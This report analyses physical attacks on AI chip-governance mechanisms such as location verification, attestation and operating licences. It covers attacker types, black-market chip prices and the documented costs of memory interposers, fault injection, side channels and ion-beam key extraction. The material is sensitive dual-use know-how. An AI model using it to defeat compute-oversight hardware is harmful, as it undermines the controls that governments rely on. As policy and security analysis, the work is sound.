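# The economics and detection of physical attacks on AI chip governance

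## What do chip-governance regimes do, and where do physical attacks come in?

Chip governance regulates artificial intelligence through the specialised processors that train and run it. A chip-governance regime is a set of rules on AI computing that a government, a treaty body or a manufacturer checks or enforces partly through functions of the chips or of devices attached to them. The rules might limit which countries a chip may operate in, how much computation a developer may use on one model, or who may use the chip. A physical attack is an attempt to defeat a chip's protection by measuring, disturbing or altering the hardware. Such attacks matter more here than in most computer security because the party subject to the rules usually owns the chips and keeps them in its own building.

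### Why chips are a point of control

Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but a processor is a physical object, and whoever holds it keeps others from using it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for governing hardware on this difference and on the supply chain's dependence on a few firms. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machines the factories need. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would leave almost all other computing unaffected.

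Large projects also need many of these chips. O'Gara and colleagues put the typical number for a frontier developer at more than 100,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. That is equivalent to only one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers as of early 2026. By this measure, someone who frees a few dozen chips from the rules gains very little.

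Export controls by themselves cover only the sale of a chip. They depend on someone being able to tell where the chip goes afterwards and who uses it, but Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they provide no way to do this. Chip-governance proposals try to fill this gap with functions in the hardware.

### Reporting location, attesting to a workload, requiring a licence

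Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys ten thousand chips on condition that they stay in the country. In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place occasionally sends each chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes time *t* puts the chip at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, and replies to several servers narrow the area further.

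Location verification exists in an early form. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In December 2025 Nvidia presented the service as optional. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer cloud firms whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use the service, and that it already monitors more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown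 University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some form of location check compulsory, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Attesting to a workload means proving something about what the chips computed. For example, until it was revoked in January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. Under such a rule, a developer might declare a run of half that size. If every chip counted its own operations and signed the count, a regulator could check the declaration by adding up the counts, without seeing the model or the data. The same approach might one day show that a developer ran a particular safety test or left a forbidden dataset out of the training.

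This is still a proposal. Chips today can attest to much less, namely their own identity and the software that controls them. Ansari sorts 20 governance mechanisms by how close they are to use, and places operation-counting and workload attestation among those that still need research and development. The H100 has counters for operations and data transfers, but its makers added them for debugging and software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a party that wants to cheat.

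An operating licence is a time-limited digital permission without which a chip stops working or runs very slowly. An exporter might ship chips to a country from which resale to China is likely, and issue each chip a licence that covers a few weeks of work. If the chips disappear, the exporter stops issuing licences for them. O'Gara and colleagues describe how such a licence could resist simple fraud. The issuer would sign each licence so that the owner could not forge one, and include the chip's identity number so that the owner could not use the licence on another chip. Each new licence would also need a higher serial number than the last, so that the owner could not reuse an old one.

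Licences of this kind are already used commercially. Intel On Demand, for example, makes customers pay to unlock certain functions of Intel's processors. For AI chips, such licences are still only an idea. Bill Foster, a member of the US House of Representatives who once designed chips, told Reuters of plans for a bill under which regulators would write rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. Nvidia said in its December 2025 announcement that its processors have no kill switches.

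### How a chip proves what it is

All three functions rest on a secret inside the chip or on the integrity of the software that runs it, usually on both.

The secret is a private key, a number that stays inside the chip. Each chip also has a matching public key, which goes to anyone who wants to check the chip's answers. The chip uses its private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits the message, but producing a fitting signature without the private key is practically impossible. The verifier (the party that checks) puts a fresh random number in every request so that the prover (the party whose chips are being checked) can't replay an old answer. An attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity or software, and the private key used to sign it is the attestation key. Ansari notes that on the H100, this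 process relies on a set of keys that Nvidia fuses onto the chip at the factory.

Nvidia's account of Fleet Intelligence describes the version of attestation in use today. A program on the server requests measurements of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, and the chip signs them. A verification service at Nvidia compares the signed values with reference values recorded when Nvidia built the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. This check runs once a day or on demand. A pass means that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but it doesn't show what the customer is computing. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so H100 owners get monitoring without attestation.

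When a chip powers up, secure boot checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature before any of it runs. The chip will not start without that signature. Without secure boot, an owner could load firmware that ignores an expired licence or counts only every other operation.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. A hospital can use one to analyse patient records on a rented chip while the cloud company's administrators see only encrypted data. This is attractive for governance because a regulator could trust a result from inside the protected part without seeing the developer's secrets.

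### Protection for the user, turned against the owner

As in the hospital example, work on chip security has mostly aimed at preserving users' privacy and confidentiality, according to O'Gara and colleagues. The expected attacker was a data thief or another tenant on the same cloud machine. In a chip-governance regime, the suspected attacker is the chip's owner, who can work on the device on a bench for as long as necessary and has a reason to want the protection removed.

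Some chips already restrict what their owners can do. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised applications, and multiplayer games that use a security chip in the player's computer to guard against cheating. Intel On Demand is another example. The stakes in these cases are small. Defeating the hardware loses a company some revenue or spoils a game, so nobody spends a state laboratory's budget on it.

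CNAS concedes that commercial versions of the technology are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. According to a RAND study quoted by Ansari, the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Makers of trusted execution environments generally do not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. The presence of keys, secure boot and attestation in AI chips is therefore little evidence of how well these features would hold against the chips' owners. CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the gap with 18 months to four years of work.

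### What an attacker gets out of it

One goal of a physical attack is to copy a chip's attestation key. An attacker who loads the key into a second device can make that device pass for the first. O'Gara and colleagues explain that this can defeat location checks, because the second device can respond to the servers from a permitted country while the real chip operates elsewhere. The verifier receives a valid signature after a plausible delay, so it can't detect the fraud from the exchange alone.

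However, a copied attestation key does not get a chip past an operating licence. The chip needs only the issuer's public key to check licences, and an attacker who extracts that key still cannot issue new ones. To run unlicensed chips, the attacker has to disable the restriction by changing the part of the chip that checks the licence, the meter that tracks use, or the mechanism that slows the chip down. The chip must still work afterwards, because the attacker wants its computing power.

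The remaining possibility is a false report, in which someone corrupts a measurement before a genuine chip signs it with its own key. If the counters on every chip in a cluster recorded only half of the operations, a training run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations would appear as 0.9 × 10^26 and fall below the reporting threshold of the old executive order, though every signature would be valid.

### Leaving traces or destroying secrets

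Designers can respond to physical attacks in two ways. Tamper-evident hardware retains traces of interference that an inspector can find, but does not prevent it. For instance, the chip's mounting might be impossible to take apart and reassemble without visible signs. Tamper-responsive hardware erases its secrets or disables itself when it detects interference. For example, a fine mesh of conductors around the chip might detect a drill, causing the device to delete the key it needs to start. Some commercial security modules, which banks and others use to protect keys, already do this.

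Tamper evidence is useful only if inspectors examine the right chips. Tamper response works without inspectors, but many designs need power to detect tampering, even while the chip is in transit. They also have to let out the heat of a processor that draws hundreds of watts, whereas much of the research on such protection concerns smart cards and other small devices that produce little heat. False alarms are another problem. If each chip's enclosure misfired only once every ten years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 27 chips a day to false alarms.

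CNAS recommends tamper evidence as the next step where occasional inspections are possible, with stronger protection to follow in later generations of chips. Ansari goes further and treats tamper evidence as the right standard for agreements between states. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of detecting it.

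### The claim about scale

Both recommendations accept that a capable attacker can break some chips. The usual argument is that this is tolerable because the attacker would need many chips. Ansari grants that states with specialised laboratories can edit or probe the circuits of an individual chip, but says "these attacks do not scale" because attacking thousands of chips is economically implausible even for those states. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a chip design intended to make that claim true. It would scatter thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would independently check for a valid licence and block some essential function without one, so an attacker would have no single point to defeat.

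An attack has a fixed cost *F*, which the attacker pays once to develop it, and a cost per chip *c*, so defeating *n* chips costs *F* + *nc*. The claim is that *c* stays high enough to make defeating thousands of chips prohibitively expensive, and that work on so many chips is hard to hide because of the people, equipment and damaged hardware involved. The difficulty of hiding the work matters only against a covert attacker, one who needs to keep the violation secret.

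*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware governance in general should be judged by whether it makes evasion meaningfully more costly and complex than it would be without such protection. This is a weaker standard than invulnerability, but a fairer one. The paper also acknowledges that chips too old to support attestation will stay in service during a long transition, and their owners need not attack them to escape the rules.

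The claim about scale is plausible but empirical, and Ansari argues for it without giving a price per chip. It would fail on cost if *c* were small relative to the value of a working chip, or if a single break, such as stealing one key that many devices accept, meant the attacker didn't have to tamper with the rest. It would fail on secrecy if thousands of altered chips could sit in a data centre and pass every check the verifier can make.

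## Who would attack, and what is a defeated chip worth to them?

Whether an attack on thousands of chips costs too much depends on who would pay for it. A cloud company that wants to avoid a reporting duty will give up at a price that a state in an arms race would barely notice. The answer also depends on what the attacker can do with the chips afterwards, and China's black market in AI chips offers some evidence on that.

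### Three ways of sorting attackers

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same categories. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend even more and are "indifferent to this being discovered". CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get around a mechanism, so the term includes an ordinary company evading a regulation.

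Ansari sorts attackers by who they are. Commercial firms want to avoid licence fees or reporting, and mostly look for firmware flaws or disguise their workloads. Well-resourced non-state groups in countries that tolerate them can buy the equipment for physical attacks but would use it selectively. States can alter individual chips in their laboratories, but Ansari thinks their more serious option is to plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

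Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* names two attackers against which to judge its design. The main one is a secret non-government project with a budget of about $1 billion that tries to unlock chips in large numbers. The harder case is a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so an attacker who unlocks a few hundred has not defeated the design.

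| Attacker | Budget | Skill and access | Fear of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, minimally adversarial | Small | Not part of the definition | Very strong |
| CNAS, covertly adversarial | Substantial | Not part of the definition | Strong |
| CNAS, openly adversarial | Very large | Not part of the definition | None |
| Ansari, commercial firm | Limited by the cost of complying | Has the chips; works mainly on firmware and workloads | Not specified |
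| Ansari, non-state group | Large | Has the chips and commercially available laboratory tools | Not specified; works where the law is permissive |
| Ansari, state | Very large | Has specialised laboratories and perhaps a hand in the supply chain | Assumed, since the defence relies on traces |
| Petrie, secret project | About $1 billion | Significant hardware expertise | Strong |
| Petrie, state | No figure | Has the chips, existing tools, perhaps a role in making the chips and unpublished ways to break encryption | None |

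The biggest disagreement is about states. For firms and non-state groups, Ansari wants evasion to cost more than compliance. For states he settles for tamper evidence, which is useful only against a state that cares about being exposed. Petrie assumes a state that doesn't care, so the chip itself has to resist tampering.

CNAS's division handles this better because it separates an attacker's fear of discovery from its identity. The same government might hide its work from inspectors one year and expel them the next. But the division doesn't measure skill, which determines whether money can buy a working attack at all. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, does divide attackers by skill. Shavit expects safeguards on the chip to deter most provers, but not well-resourced ones with unlimited physical access.

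### What a single chip is worth

A server with eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips, costs about $550,000 in the United States, or roughly $69,000 per chip, according to *倒卖B300* (财经杂志, 2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing. In Shenzhen, where US export controls make the server contraband, dealers quoted 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April 2026 and more than 17 million on 10 October. By early December the quoted price had reached $3 million, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. That is $375,000 per chip, more than five times the American price.

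These are asking prices, and few may have led to sales. 财经杂志 followed a middleman who spent two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen without closing a deal. One evening he joined a crowd of 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked was also a middleman. 方 reports that Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300s and that buyers were settling for older models. The true premium could therefore be well below the $306,000 per chip the quotes imply, though it is clearly large.

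That premium is for smuggled chips that work anywhere, with no location check or licence to defeat. What an attack would add to a chip's value depends on the rule it defeats:

- **Operating licence.** A chip that has lost its licence is worth little more than its parts. Unlocking it restores nearly the whole price, up to $375,000 in China at December's quotes.
- **Location check.** If the check only reports where a chip is, the chip works wherever it goes, and the attack hides the move. It is worth at most the $306,000 difference between the two markets, minus the cost of getting the chip across the border.
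- **Workload report.** The chip has the same resale value whether its reports are true or false. The attack is worth only as much as the activity it conceals.

An unlocked chip also stays valuable for years. B300s rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November, according to 方. A chip rented out around the clock at that rate would earn about $63,000 a year before power and other costs, close to its American purchase price. The Chinese asking price equals about six years of that rent. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers with Nvidia's A100, by then five years old, tripled in price in China to as much as $82,000. An attack that takes three years to develop could therefore still be profitable on chips bought when development began.

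Several things could reduce the premium. Nvidia refuses service and technical support for B300 systems diverted to China (快科技, *对华禁售有钱也能买到*, 2026), although independent repair shops there already salvage parts from broken Nvidia boards. President Trump has said the United States may allow sales of B300-generation chips to China in two or three years, once a newer generation is out. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. A buyer who expects the ban to end or a domestic substitute to arrive has less reason to pay for an attack now.

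Stricter enforcement can increase the premium. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers then offered thousands of B300s intended for data centres that rent to Chinese customers. Inside China, rents for B300s rose by almost 10% from mid-November. American rents fell by about 7% between October and late November, which 方 attributes to plentiful supply. If a rule makes chips cheaper where they are legal and more expensive where they are not, it increases the reward for smuggling them, and so for defeating any location check meant to prevent that.

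### Ten thousand chips are worth more than ten thousand times one

A reseller can sell each chip separately, so a thousand chips bring in about a thousand times as much as one. Their value to a developer of frontier models does not scale this way, because a training run needs a minimum amount of computing power within a useful time.

An H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, would take almost 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the old US reporting threshold. A thousand chips would need nearly eight years, by which time the model would be out of date. Ten thousand would finish in nine and a half months, and 100,000 in 29 days. For a project that already has 10,000 chips, adding one more would shorten the run by about 40 minutes.

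If *v* is the resale value of a chip and *S* is the strategic value of the model that the run produces, *n* defeated chips are therefore worth roughly *nv* to such a project when *n* is below some threshold *N*, and *nv* + *S* above it. For a state that expects a military advantage, *S* could be far larger than the price of the hardware. The chips also have to exchange data quickly during training, so ten thousand scattered among small owners are worth less to the project than ten thousand in one cluster. Shavit accordingly proposes detecting large training runs, and an inspector needs to find only one of the chips that took part in a run to detect it.

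Ten thousand B300s in 1,250 servers would cost about $690 million at American prices. If Petrie's $1 billion budget has to cover the chips, about $310 million remains, or $31,000 per chip, for the attack, the building and the electricity. At December's Chinese asking prices, the whole $1 billion would buy fewer than 2,700 chips. A secret project of this size would do much better to buy restricted chips legally and defeat them, provided defeating them cost less than $31,000 each.

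Distributed training weakens this threshold, however, because it spreads a run over several sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. They reduce the need to have the chips in one place, but a run still requires many chips.

Fine-tuning is a more serious exception. Adapting an existing model this way typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to a source Ansari cites. One per cent of 10^26 operations would occupy a thousand H100s for a month. Someone who has obtained a capable model and wants only to retrain or run it gets real value from far fewer than 10,000 chips. Petrie's target is therefore reasonable for rules on training new frontier models but much too lenient for rules on using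 or modifying existing ones.

### Do attackers compare the cost with the cost of complying?

Ansari's standard for firms and non-state groups assumes that they will comply if evasion costs more than compliance. This makes sense for a company that can get a licence by paying a fee or filing a report. But a buyer legally barred from having the chips can comply only by doing without them, so the cost of an attack must exceed the chips' full value to deter that buyer. For B300s in China, that could mean hundreds of thousands of dollars per chip, which is much harder to exceed than a licence fee.

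The comparison also assumes that attackers know roughly what they will gain. 财经杂志 describes former restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon operators rushing into the B300 trade with little understanding of it. Most make no money, and they risk fraud and prosecution. People like this will not set up a semiconductor laboratory, but they might well pay someone who offers to carry out an attack. A regime that makes attacks unprofitable on average will still face some from people who misjudge what they will gain.

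### Do firms fear penalties?

The usual argument about deterrence comes from cryptography. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell's work on covert adversaries, as summarised in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, holds that cheating is deterred when

*pL* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the loss that follows and *G* the expected gain. A firm that moved a thousand B300s to China and gained the full $306,000 on each would make $306 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed about $3 billion.

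A large cloud company could plausibly lose that much, since it has lawful customers and depends on Nvidia for its next generation of chips. The sell-off in November suggests that such firms respond to rules. According to Stan, one seller told the marketplace GPU Mart that it was selling because of the new US rule.

A shell company with no other business can lose only what it owns. Smugglers also spread the risk among many people, and dealers in Shenzhen told 财经杂志 that each additional middleman further shields the participants from danger. The buyer at the end of the chain may be out of reach. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) says that in China this is "just a market", even though the exports break US law, but it probably overstates the buyers' safety, since 财经杂志 reports legal risks in both countries. US prosecutors have arrested two Chinese nationals in California for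 allegedly smuggling tens of millions of dollars' worth of the chips, but they cannot arrest the staff of a laboratory in Shenzhen. A penalty on the exporter deters the buyer only by making chips scarcer and more expensive, which also makes the next shipment more profitable.

### Do states fear exposure?

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes that members of an international agreement will want to keep any violation secret "even in the worst case". *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a similar assumption about the prover, which accepts monitoring and exploits any gap that carries little risk of detection, but is defeated if it is discovered even once. If this is right, the verifier has a great advantage, because the prover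 has to escape notice every time, whereas in ordinary computer security the defender has to stop every attack.

The assumption is plausible for a state that joined an agreement because it wanted the others to hold back. Exposure would free the others from their promises and might bring sanctions. The assumption is much less plausible for export controls. China never agreed to the American restrictions and objects to them publicly, so if a Chinese laboratory were found to have unlocked an Nvidia chip, China would not have broken any commitment.

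Even between parties to a treaty, a race for military advantage could undermine deterrence. O'Gara and colleagues point out that covert evasion might bring significant economic or military advantages, and that parties who suspect their rivals of cheating may fear falling behind if they comply. Such suspicion increases *G*, since the extra model might decide who leads. It also reduces *L*, because a state that expects the agreement to collapse anyway loses little by breaking it. If *G* exceeds *L*, the condition *pL* > *G* fails even when detection is certain.

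Earlier detection can deter cheating even when a higher chance of detection would not. The condition above assumes that the cheat keeps the gain after discovery. If inspectors find the violation early enough to stop the training run, the cheat loses the gain as well, and cheating is deterred when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*. If *G* equals *L*, any detection probability above one half is then enough. But this requires that the other parties can stop the run, by cutting off licences or by some pressure outside the chips. Detection and response would also have to be quick, because a state with 100,000 altered H100s would need to hide a run of 10^26 operations for only 29 days, and once it had the model, discovery might no longer deter it.

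## What does it cost to break the protection of one chip?

Petrie's secret project could spend at most about $31,000 per chip on breaking the protection of ten thousand B300s. Researchers have broken the protection of other hardware with equipment costing from under $1,000 to several hundred thousand dollars. Nearly all of this evidence concerns server processors and cheap microcontrollers, so it is only an indirect guide to the cost of breaking an AI chip's protection.

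### Eavesdropping on a server's memory

A server's main processor keeps most of its working data in memory modules that plug into slots on the circuit board. Anyone with physical access to the machine can reach the connections between processor and memory, so a processor with a trusted execution environment encrypts protected data before sending it out. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated a way around this protection in *TEE.fail*. They recorded the encrypted traffic with an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot, which they built for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, and companies that relied on these environments had often argued that physical attacks needed an expensive laboratory.

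The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An eavesdropper can't read the text but can see when a value recurs. The pattern of recurrences during a single signing operation was enough to reveal the key. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers did not have this flaw, because its encryption changed with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped this feature on servers to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

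The servers were fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. An Intel processor uses the stolen key to certify its attestation keys, so the team could create its own and sign statements about any software on any machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack took about 15 minutes and that one forged attestation passed at the highest level even though it contained nonsensical measurements. WireTap, a similar attack on servers with an older type of memory, took less than 45 minutes and also cost under $1,000.

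These figures are for repeating the attack. To develop it, six researchers from two universities and a company had to work out how Intel's processors distribute data across memory and learn to control the timing of the protected software precisely. In the cost formula *F* + *nc*, the equipment and the 15 minutes help to estimate *c*, while *F* was mostly specialist labour that nobody has priced.

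The team also attacked AMD's newest server processors, which have a feature meant to hide encrypted memory from snooping software. The feature does not protect against someone listening on the physical connection, and the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. These were the program's own keys, not AMD's attestation keys.

An attacker doesn't need an interposer for EPYC Milan, an older AMD generation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind each processor's attestation key. An owner looking for the cheapest way to copy a key would try something like it before buying any equipment.

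### The Nvidia chip kept its key

An AI server contains ordinary processors, usually from Intel or AMD, which load programs and feed data to the AI chips. When a customer rents protected computing, the processor and the AI chip each supply an attestation, and the customer has to trust that both attestations come from the same machine.

Chuang and colleagues took keys only from the server's processor. After forging the processor's attestation, they presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as though it came from their own. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without protection.

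The Nvidia attestation was genuine, and the researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip. The attack broke the link between the chip that signed the attestation and the machine that did the work. A workload report that depends on the server's processor could fail in the same way. The attack would not affect an operating licence enforced inside the AI chip, or the key an AI chip uses to sign its replies in a location check. An attacker also cannot simply repeat the method on the AI chip, because the H100's main memory sits in the same package as the processor, leaving no slot for an interposer.

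### Why the manufacturers will not fix it

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), issued the day the attack became public, says the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on such physical attacks. AMD also considers them out of scope and plans no firmware updates, according to the Ritual developer's essay. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* (2026) still listed modified hardware as the remedy for both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another 2025 interposer attack. The servers now in use will therefore stay vulnerable until their owners retire them.

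For cloud customers, the manufacturers' position is defensible. The essay describes Google's data centres, which have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would have to get the equipment past these defences, install it on a running server and retrieve the data, and several people would know about it. In a chip-governance regime, however, the suspected attacker is the data centre's operator, who employs the guards.

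Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from processors known to be in secure locations. Some blockchain projects have begun to do this. A regulator could do the same only if it had evidence, other than the attestation, of where the processor was and who had physical access to it.

### Disturbing a chip while it works

Fault injection can make a chip skip or garble a step in a program by briefly disturbing it, for example with a dip in the supply voltage or a flash of laser light. If that step checks a signature, the chip may run software it should have rejected.

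The best public evidence on the cost of breaking one chip's protection comes from the RP2350, a microcontroller from the British company Raspberry Pi that sells for about a dollar. The chip has secure boot and circuits that detect voltage disturbances. In August 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from the chip's permanent memory within a month. Nobody did, and the company then doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that it received four valid entries, and the company paid $20,000 for each.

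Three of the four winners used disturbances. Aedan Cullen got the chip to start with a debugging function turned on, even though its settings had switched it off. Marius Muench disturbed the supply voltage to get past secure boot, and described the work as a project of several months with many dead ends. Kévin Courdesses avoided the voltage detectors by using a laser he built himself. *Security Highlight* (2025), an article by the test equipment maker Keysight, counts his laser among several home-made systems that have brought the cost of laser attacks below €1,000.

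The chip has to survive such an attack. Courdesses had to grind away part of the package to expose the silicon, but the chip then ran the software he gave it. Fault injection can therefore threaten an operating licence, and Ansari names licence checks and usage counters as possible targets. He is particularly concerned about designs like Petrie's, whose security blocks are extremely small and presumably have little room for countermeasures. But a fault lasts only an instant. Unless it allowed a lasting change, the attacker would have to repeat it at the next licence check, and in Petrie's design the same fault would have to succeed in a great many blocks.

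Raspberry Pi also hired the security firm Hextree to test the detectors. Even at their most sensitive setting, the detectors missed enough disturbances to make attacks feasible. Raspberry Pi had designed the chip to resist fault injection, but said afterwards that it had overestimated how well the detectors worked and how costly and complex laser attacks were.

### Measuring a chip's emissions

A chip's power use and electromagnetic radiation vary slightly with the data it processes. Someone who records them many times while the chip uses a key may be able to work out the key. This does not damage the chip. Ansari considers such attacks on compact encryption circuits feasible with commercially available tools, but gives no price. The attacks matter most for attestation keys, since a licence check need not contain a secret.

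The defence against this method has done better. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 to anyone who could use it to recover a key from the RP2350's encryption software, which splits sensitive values into random parts and shuffles the order of its operations. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that nobody had won after almost six months, so the company switched off the shuffling to make the task easier. It later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026.

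An unclaimed prize of $20,000 is weak evidence that the protection is strong. One reader commented under the announcement that the sum was far too low to attract people with the necessary skill, and the company's earlier challenge also looked unbeatable for its first month. Still, the company offered the same prize for both challenges, and attacks that disturb the chip succeeded much sooner.

### Reading a key from the silicon

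The fourth winner of the RP2350 contest was the security company IOActive, which read the chip's memory directly. The memory consists of antifuses, tiny insulating layers that store a bit when a high voltage permanently breaks through them. Manufacturers had long sold antifuses as high-security storage. IOActive examined them with a focused ion beam, a machine that aims a narrow stream of charged atoms at a sample to image or cut it. Chipmakers routinely use these machines to find out why a chip failed.

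IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) gives unusually specific figures for the time and money an attack takes. A skilled person would need one to two weeks to develop the attack on practice chips, then one to two days to extract a key from each target. The focused ion beam (FIB) machine costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy and tens of thousands a year to run, but an attacker can rent time on one at a university. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, who did the work at IOActive, write in their conference slides, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), that "A few k$ of FIB time goes a long way".

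The result was incomplete because the method reveals only whether at least one antifuse in each pair holds a 1. Raspberry Pi therefore wrote that IOActive had "(almost)" demonstrated the extraction. IOActive believes further work could separate the pairs, but its first experiment failed.

The method removes the wiring above the memory and the beam erodes what lies beneath, so the attacker ends up with a key but no working chip. IOActive mentions only a small risk of damaging the chip before the attacker has the data. Losing the chip hardly matters if it is a microcontroller that costs a dollar, but a B300 would cost far more than a few thousand dollars of machine time. The attack makes sense only if the key is worth more than the chip, which depends on how many other devices can use the key.

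| Type of attack | Equipment | Skill and time | Effect on the chip | What it yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping on memory (Chuang and colleagues) | Under $1,000 | Specialists to develop; hobbyists could repeat it, in about 15 minutes | None to the processor | Key behind an Intel server processor's attestation |
| Disturbance (RP2350 challenge) | Under €1,000 for a self-built laser | Specialist; months for one winner | Survives; the laser requires opening the package | Secret from a microcontroller, and control of its software |
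| Emissions (second RP2350 challenge) | Commercial measuring tools | Specialist; up to millions of recordings | None | Nothing in almost six months |
| Reading silicon (IOActive) | Several hundred thousand dollars, or a few thousand in rent | Skilled laboratory worker; 1–2 weeks, then 1–2 days per chip | Destroyed | Stored bits, in pairs |
| Editing silicon in an AI chip | No public figure | No public figure | Serious risk of failure | No public result |

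### How far this carries over to smaller features

The RP2350 is made on a 40-nanometre process and the H100 on a 5-nanometre-class process. These names no longer match any one dimension on the chip, but the H100's features are several times smaller. IOActive has not tried its technique on other processes or other suppliers' antifuses. It expects the technique to work broadly, and Zonenberg and colleagues conclude that "any secret in on chip memory can and will be extracted". A partial success on one old process is not enough to support so general a claim.

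It isn't safe to assume the opposite either. Reading a key depends on the size of the memory cell that holds it, which can be larger than the smallest transistor on the chip. The imaging relies on basic physics that a designer can't change. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend that future chips encrypt the stored key, so that an attacker would first have to reconstruct part of the chip's logic. This would raise the cost of developing the attack, and a chip with tens of billions of transistors has many more places to hide that logic than a microcontroller.

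Editing is harder than reading because the chip has to work afterwards. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that the features of advanced chips are too small for most common ion-beam editing tools. In its proposed design, an attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits per chip, each next to circuits the chip needs to function.

jonathan h, a commenter on the forum LessWrong with ties to TamperSec, a company that develops protective enclosures for AI hardware, disputed the point about resolution in 2025. The commenter wrote that ordinary gallium beams can edit features down to about 7 nanometres, and that helium beams, at three to five times the cost, can reach 1 to 2. The H100's smallest features would then be within reach at 9 to 12 nanometres. That last figure came from asking the AI model Claude, and the commenter also assigned the H100 to the wrong manufacturing process.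 Even so, jonathan h called altering the logic of an H100 the most advanced invasive attack imaginable at present.

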